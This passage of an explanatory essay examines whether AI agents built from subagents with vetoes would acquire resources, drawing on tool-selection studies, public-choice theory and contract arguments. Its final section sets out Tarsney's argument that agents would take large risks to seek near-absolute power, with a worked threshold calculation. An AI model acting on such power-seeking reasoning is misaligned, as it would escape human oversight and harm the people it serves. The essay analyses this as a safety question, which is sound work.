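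Making the right tool more prominent in the text corrected few of the errors. Moving it to the top of the list corrected 18 percent, and listing it twice corrected 17 percent. Directly increasing the model's attention to it corrected 91 percent. Chen concludes that the models fail when they turn what they have read into a choice.

The 91 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenter had to know which tool was right in order to boost it. The boosted text also included the tool's name, which the model may have copied. When Chen boosted only the rest of the description, the model corrected 44 percent of its errors but got 39 percent of its previously correct choices wrong. A method that used the model's own attention, without knowing the answer, raised accuracy by about 12 points. The 21 percent chance level implies that the model chose from only about five tools, so the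 results may not apply to lists of hundreds.

With long lists, it is harder to separate the effect of bad choices from the effect of having more to read. According to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of requests where a model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent as tool descriptions filled more of its input space. Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took more than 100 seconds to respond with 120 tools and more than 200 seconds with 180. The delay comes from having more to read, but the failure to call any tool could come from the amount of text, the number of options or both.

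*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) similarly reports that giving a model 100 search results instead of 10 almost guaranteed that they included the relevant material, but lowered the accuracy of the model's answers by 10 to 16 points.

Developers can shorten the menu by using a retrieval system to select a few tools for each request. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compares always showing five tools with showing a shorter list whose length depends on the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, chose the right tool 87.1 percent of the time from lists of five and 93.1 percent of the time from the adaptive lists. When the retrieval system included the right tool but did not rank it first, accuracy rose from 60.9 to 76.8 percent. Some of this gain may come from the retrieval system making the choice itself, since a model given only one tool has little chance of picking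 the wrong one.

Retrieving a shortlist makes the agent's choice easier, but it can also leave out the tool that the agent needs. In a test with 3,251 tools, lists of five contained the right tool only 64.7 percent of the time, and the adaptive lists contained it 61.9 percent of the time. When the retrieval system ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the adaptive lists included it 16.7 percent of the time, while lists of five always missed it.

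People seem to cope better than AI agents with a long list of tools. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 47 office and shopping tasks and more than 300 tools. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55 percent of the tasks, while three volunteers with the same instructions and tool descriptions completed 94 percent. The length of the list explains only part of this gap, because the models also skipped necessary checks and gave up after recoverable errors.

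It isn't clear whether newer models lose less from extra tools. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025) found that specialised tools gave GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 only slightly better results on average than web search alone. Accuracy fell on tasks that covered several fields, where the agents had all the tools. In the single-field tests, the agents had only that field's tools, so their set of tools changed instead of simply growing. Sonnet 4.6, which came out later than GPT-5, still made noticeably more errors with five tools than with a shorter list. These experiments used different tasks and tool lists, so the sizes of their losses aren't comparable, and developers have since released stronger models.

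### Why a subagent may block a resource it wants

A subagent may veto a resource that would benefit it if used well, because it expects a bad choice later. The woman with the lunchtime craving is an example, if we treat her as a committee of two. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory her preferences never change, while in an older theory by Robert Strotz her morning and lunchtime selves want different things. Gul and Pesendorfer note that removing the hamburger is never a clear improvement in Strotz's theory, because it makes the lunchtime self worse off.

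Suppose the default plan is lunch at the vegetarian restaurant, and a friend offers her a voucher for a free meal at a place that serves both dishes. The morning self values a free meal at 2 more than the same meal at full price, so it would value a free vegetarian dish at 12, compared with 10 for the default plan. But the lunchtime self will order the hamburger, which is worth only 6 to the morning self even when it's free. So the morning self vetoes the voucher. It can't accept the voucher and veto the hamburger later, because the lunchtime self will make that decision alone.

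The archivist and the mathematician might also veto the site away from the wetland, which offers them gains of 4 and 6. Suppose the committee has to pay a guard, which costs each subagent 1. Only one plan for the site brings any gains, and the committee chooses between plans as randomly as the chooser with duds. With 10 useless plans, it picks the good one 42 percent of the time, so the archivist expects a net gain of 0.42 × 4 − 1 = 0.7. With 100 useless plans, the archivist expects to lose about 0.7 and the mathematician about 0.6, so both veto the site, though they would accept it if they trusted the committee to pick the good plan.

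Even a subagent that can veto every later plan may not trust itself to use the veto correctly. Suppose there is no guard, and the servers track water levels in the wetland, a use worth 0.5 to the conservationist. The site also makes several plans possible that would each leave the conservationist 1 worse off. The conservationist's estimates of the plans' effects have standard normal errors, and it consents to any plan that seems to leave it better off. It therefore has a 16 percent chance of wrongly consenting to any one of these plans.

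If the others propose ten such plans in turn until one passes, the conservationist has an 82 percent chance of consenting to one. Its expected loss of 0.82 is more than the 0.5 it gains from tracking the water, so it vetoes the site. With four harmful plans, its expected loss would be just under 0.5, so it would let the committee have the site.

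## How a group of subagents can restore agreement

If one subagent vetoes an acquisition but the others would gain more from it than the objector would lose, they can often change the terms so that the objector has no reason to refuse.

### Charging those who gain

The site away from the wetland offers gains of 4 to the archivist, 0 to the conservationist and 6 to the mathematician. The conservationist vetoed it when a guard cost 3 and each subagent had to pay 1. Suppose instead that the archivist pays 1.2, the mathematician pays 1.8 and the conservationist pays nothing, so the two who gain each give up 30 percent of their gain. The net changes are then 2.8, 0 and 4.2, and no one objects.

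Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), made payments of this kind central to their theory of voting. One chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, discusses a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. If the damage exceeds the cost of stopping the smoke, a tax on the homeowners could pay for equipment to stop it, and both they and the factory's owners would vote for the tax. If reaching agreement uses no resources, a proposal can win everyone's consent exactly when the people who gain can compensate those who lose. The homeowners may resent paying the polluter, but when anyone can veto a proposal, bargaining starts from what would happen without an agreement, and here the factory would keep producing smoke.

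Charging upkeep to the subagents that gain also affects how much the committee acquires. In the earlier server example, each block needed 3 in upkeep, and the first three blocks brought total gains of 10, 5 and 2.5. If the archivist and the mathematician pay 1.2 and 1.8 for the second block, they are still 0.8 and 1.2 better off. The third block brings less than its upkeep, so at least one of them would be worse off with it, and they stop at two. When all three subagents shared the upkeep, the mathematician wanted a third block because the others were paying two-thirds of its upkeep.

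Compensation has to be something the loser values. The site that takes cooling water from the wetland changes the three utilities by 8, −6 and 6. The archivist and the mathematician might buy the conservationist another marsh to make up for the damage. But if the conservationist cares only about this wetland, the other two have nothing to offer.

The subagents also have to agree on who pays what. Any split of the guard's 3 between the archivist and the mathematician would leave both better off, so each has a reason to pretend that the site is worth little to it in order to pay less. Buchanan and Tullock point out that effort spent on this bargaining is wasted from the group's point of view, because whatever one member wins, another loses. They expect the effort to rise with the number of people who must consent, probably at an increasing rate.

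One remedy is to decide in small steps, so that less is at stake each time. In *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?*, Buchanan describes a community that decides both the upkeep of a beach and each person's share of the bill by a series of unanimous votes. He doubts this would work well in practice, because voting takes time and people can still gain by using their veto to bargain hard.

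Large groups may not reach agreement at all. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studied groups in which everyone must consent and only each member knows what a proposal is worth to them. It proved that, if members' values are independent and some mild conditions hold, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows.

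Suppose each of 100 subagents is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1 from a resource, so the group's net gain is about 100. A subagent that loses needs a payment of 1 before it will consent, but one that gains can claim the same payment by pretending to lose. A single extra claim is unlikely to prevent agreement in such a large group, but if all 100 subagents claim the payment, none is left to fund it.

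This result assumes that the members of a group can hide what they want from one another, so it may apply less to the parts of a single mind than to a hundred voters.

### A right to return the resource

If one subagent fears that a resource will turn out badly, the others can offer it the right to return the resource, even if they would rather keep it.

The right is only useful if the problem appears in time. Suppose the site has a 0.2 probability of contamination, which would leave the conservationist 10 worse off if the committee kept the site. A clean site would bring the conservationist 2, because the servers would track water levels. If contamination comes to light before the right expires with probability q, the conservationist's expected change is

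0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 10 = 2q − 0.4

It accepts the site if q is at least 0.2. Without the water tracking, it would have nothing to gain from the site. Its expected change would be 2q − 2, so it would accept only if the committee were certain to discover any contamination in time.

Someone also has to cover the cost of a return. In an earlier version of the example, clearing a contaminated site cost each of the three subagents 5, or 15 in total. If the seller promised to take the site back and faced the same cost, it would expect to lose 0.2 × 15 = 3 and would raise its price by at least that much. The archivist and the mathematician could pay the extra 3, as they paid for the guard. The expected changes would then be 2, 0 and 3, so a return right combined with compensation can win consent when the committee can't dispose of the site for free.

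But a right that protects one subagent puts the others at risk. After the archivist spends months moving texts onto the servers, the conservationist could send the site back, or threaten to do so unless it gets a share of the gains. The archivist would probably ask that the right apply only if a soil test finds contamination. Returning the site also doesn't undo responses that have already happened, such as a rival library's purchase of old texts.

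### Rules about use

The committee can also agree beforehand on what it will do with a resource. Suppose the site by the wetland could run a smaller set of servers cooled by air, which would change the utilities by 3, 0 and 2. A committee that picks the plan with the highest total will still use the wetland's water, because that plan totals 8 − 6 + 6 = 8 and the air-cooled plan totals 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. So the conservationist vetoes the site. If a rule forbids taking the water, only the air-cooled plan is left, and all three can accept it.

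The archivist and the mathematician would prefer to break this rule as soon as they have the site. If the committee can repeal the rule by the same method it uses to choose plans, the conservationist has gained nothing. So either repeal must require the conservationist's consent, or someone outside the committee must enforce the rule. Landowners sometimes arrange outside enforcement by giving a conservation trust the legal right to stop anyone, including later owners, from building on a field.

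The subagents might instead keep to the rule by themselves. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a formal study of agents that can't rank all their options, discusses resolute choosers, who pick the best plan at the start and carry it out even if they later prefer something else. If the woman with the lunchtime craving were resolute, she could accept the restaurant voucher, because she would order the vegetarian dish as planned. But this assumes that the chooser is resolute, and people who are good at sticking to their plans may not need the rule.

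Fixed rules also work badly in circumstances nobody foresaw. A ban on taking water would apply even during a flood, when pumping some out might help the wetland. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that subagents may do better to commit to a policy, which can take new information into account. For example, the servers could use the water only when it rises above a certain mark. But the subagents would then also have to agree on the mark and on who measures it.

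Restricting how a resource is used does not prevent harm that comes from merely holding it. For example, a fence around the site blocks the same animals whatever the servers are used for.

### Bundling acquisitions

Sometimes two proposals that would each fail can pass together. Suppose the archivist wants a bookbinding machine, which would be worth 4 to it but would disturb the mathematician. The mathematician wants more computers, whose heat would damage some of the texts:

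| | Archivist | Mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Bookbinding machine | +4 | −1 |
| Computers | −1 | +4 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |

The mathematician vetoes the machine and the archivist vetoes the computers, but neither vetoes the two together. Bundling requires no payments between the subagents, so it can work when they have no common currency.

The bundle works because each subagent wants its own item more than it minds the other's. If each lost 4 instead of 1 from the other's item, the bundle would leave both no better or worse off. *Simple Majority Voting*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, similarly argues that vote trading in a democracy changes the outcome only when the minority feels more strongly about an issue than the majority does.

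A bundle passes only if it leaves no subagent with a veto worse off. If the conservationist loses 0.5 from the machine and 0.5 from the computers, the bundle lowers the conservationist's utility by 1 and raises the other two subagents' utilities by 3 each, so it fails. The committee would have to add something that benefits the conservationist too, and each addition may harm another subagent.

Bundling can also make it harder to lie. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) considers a group that faces many independent copies of the same problem. Each member has a limited number of claims for each preference, based on how often they can be expected to hold it. For example, a subagent that strongly wants about half of all acquisitions may say so for only 50 out of 100. If it uses a claim on something it hardly cares about, it has one fewer for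 something it really wants, so it does best by being as truthful as possible. The losses from hidden preferences become negligible as the number of decisions grows.

Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later loosened one of the published bounds but confirmed that the proportion of lies still vanishes. Concealment therefore becomes a worse problem as a committee adds members, but a smaller one as the same members make more decisions. Linking decisions helps only a committee that makes many similar decisions and knows roughly how often its members want things, so it can't help with a one-time offer of a site.

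### Contracts before the offers arrive

If the bookbinding machine arrives this year and the computers arrive next year, the archivist can accept the machine and then veto the computers. The mathematician can foresee this, so it vetoes the machine. A committee that gets its offers one at a time therefore needs an agreement that still binds its members when later offers arrive.

David and John's pizzas pose the same problem. John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would raise David's utility by 2 and lower John's by 1. David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would lower his utility by 1 and raise John's by 2. Together, the two swaps would raise each person's utility by 1. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell propose that David and John sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which John gives up his veto over the first swap and David gives up his veto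 over the second.

The contract can fail if one offer is much more common. Suppose that on 20 percent of evenings they have mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy, and on 50 percent they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David's average utility changes by

0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1

so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with a probability of only 40 percent, which they settle by drawing a random number after signing. On average they then swap into anchovy as often as they swap out of it. They have anchovy as often as before, mushroom 20 percentage points less often and pepperoni 20 points more often, and each gains 0.2.

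The same method works whenever a committee prefers option B to option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. With suitable probabilities, a contract can keep C as likely as before and shift some probability from A to B. Wentworth and Lorell show that if no such set of three options exists, the options fall into tiers, and the committee prefers everything in a higher tier to everything in a lower one, so a utility function can describe its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the subagents have an incentive to keep making contracts until the committee behaves like a single agent with a single goal.

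The subagents in a committee with such a contract need to agree unanimously only when they sign it, so the committee could acquire many resources that the veto rule would have blocked. But some of these acquisitions would make a subagent worse off. On some evenings John ends up with anchovy when he would rather have kept the mushroom, and he can no longer refuse. He signed the contract because he expected to gain on average.

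Buchanan and Tullock had a similar idea about constitutions. People who don't know which side of future votes they will be on may unanimously agree to let a majority decide, if they expect to lose less from being outvoted than from endless bargaining. The conservationist might not sign such an agreement, because it already knows that most proposals will benefit the other two.

### Objections to the contract argument

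Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument, say that somebody else should make it rigorous, and list several problems with it. One is that David and John ignore future offers whenever they consider a swap, yet sign a contract because of those offers. This would make sense if a designer, or evolution, had arranged the preferences of short-sighted subagents in advance. Otherwise, subagents that can plan ahead when they sign should be able to plan ahead when they trade.

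The contract also requires a realistic chance of both swaps. If nobody offers pepperoni for anchovy, John gives up his veto and gets nothing in return. Irreversible acquisitions create the same problem. If the committee drains the wetland in exchange for a promise of better wetland later, and the offer never comes, the conservationist can't get the original wetland back.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley's objection with Dynamic Strong Maximality, an alternative to the myopic veto rule. An agent that follows this rule looks ahead at the plans open to it. Among the plans acceptable at the time, it avoids any that another of them strictly beat at an earlier stage. If the agent has mushroom and foresees both offers, it won't end up with mushroom, because it prefers pepperoni. It avoids the loss without a contract and without ranking anchovy against the others.

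Its preferences also don't gradually become complete as it makes more choices. The article compares it to a mule that can't decide between hay and water and picks one arbitrarily. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. The article proves that, for agents that can't foresee their future choices, some sets of options will always remain unranked.

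This is a good reply to the claim that any sensible agent must end up with a utility function, but it is less useful to a committee whose members want protection. The agent has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so Dynamic Strong Maximality allows it to stop at anchovy, which would leave John with a utility of 1 instead of 2. John still needs a guarantee that David will go on to accept the pepperoni, and that guarantee would itself be a kind of contract.

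*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* discusses whether anything pushes real systems to make such contracts. One character, J, argues that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources, but puts no similar pressure on systems whose choices depend on what they already have. N replies that these systems pass up gains, which is reason enough to change. N's argument seems right if making a contract uses no resources, but a committee may reasonably pass up a gain of 0.2 if writing the contract would use up 0.3.

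Most economists deny that a single utility function can describe most real markets. If they are right, a third party should be able to arrange the missing contracts and keep part of the gains. As a rough test, Wentworth and Lorell ask economists why they aren't rich yet. One possible answer is that these contracts are expensive to design and sell. Wentworth and Lorell expect that most of the work would go into making the benefits obvious to ordinary people. They also accept that bargaining could break down. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem makes this likely for large committees whose members can hide their preferences.

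### What greater capability changes

A committee would need fewer of these devices if the four conditions came closer to holding as agents became more capable. Better reasoning should reduce bad choices and the effort of inspecting options. In an earlier example, a chooser had to inspect 99 options, each inspection reduced his payoff by 0.01, and his net gain was zero. If each inspection reduced it by only 0.0001, his net gain from the same menu would be 0.98. But more capable agents may also have longer menus, and with 9,999 options his net gain would again be zero.

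Reducing the loss from thinking isn't enough to persuade a subagent with nothing to gain. The conservationist refused to study new plans at a loss of 0.1 each because none of them benefited it, and it would still refuse at 0.001. At 0.001, however, it would lose only 0.02 by studying 20 plans, which the archivist and the mathematician could easily make up to it if they had something it wanted.

Better reasoning alone does not remove upkeep, liabilities or other agents' responses. An owner who reasons well still has to feed her horse, although she may find a cheaper stable. A reputation for good reasoning can even make other agents' responses worse. In the bridge example, the attacker went ahead because it could rely on the defender to make the sensible choice.

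Gallow bases his doubt that costs fall with intelligence on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's view that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires, Gallow says, we should be sceptical of armchair claims about what it would find costly. He adds that being a billionaire might help him pursue his own ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail.

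A more capable agent can often do the same job with less time and energy, but the job's other drawbacks remain. If a machine could put up the fence around the site in a minute, the archivist would save some work, but the fence would still keep the conservationist's animals from the wetland.

Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is easy to rank because it offers everything other situations do. No agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer another situation to it, and most would strictly prefer it to most alternatives. Absolute power is probably impossible, but near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, since small changes in what an agent can achieve make only small differences to its expected utility.

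Agents may also take large risks to get near-absolute power. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1, near-absolute power at 0.99, and both its worst outcome and a failed attempt at 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.05, it will try whenever its chance of success is above about 5 percent, but if they are worth 0.9, the chance must be above about 91 percent. Tarsney therefore makes exceptions for agents that already have very good prospects and for cases where seeking power is very costly.

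He contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, like the present human one, where even the most powerful can't hope to get close to absolute power. In such a world, seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how AI agents would behave there.

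Near-absolute power would also bring a single agent closer to meeting the conditions on disposal, upkeep and other agents' responses, since it could get rid of almost anything, maintain almost anything and stop almost anyone from interfering. In a committee, though, the power belongs to the whole group. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all have absolute power at once, because they are so deferential that each could get any topping just by suggesting it. When agents want different things and won't defer, he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. If the conservationist could always hold the committee to its default plan, it would have no reason to refuse near-absolute power for the group. If it couldn't, accepting that power would help the archivist and the mathematician gain control of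 every wetland.
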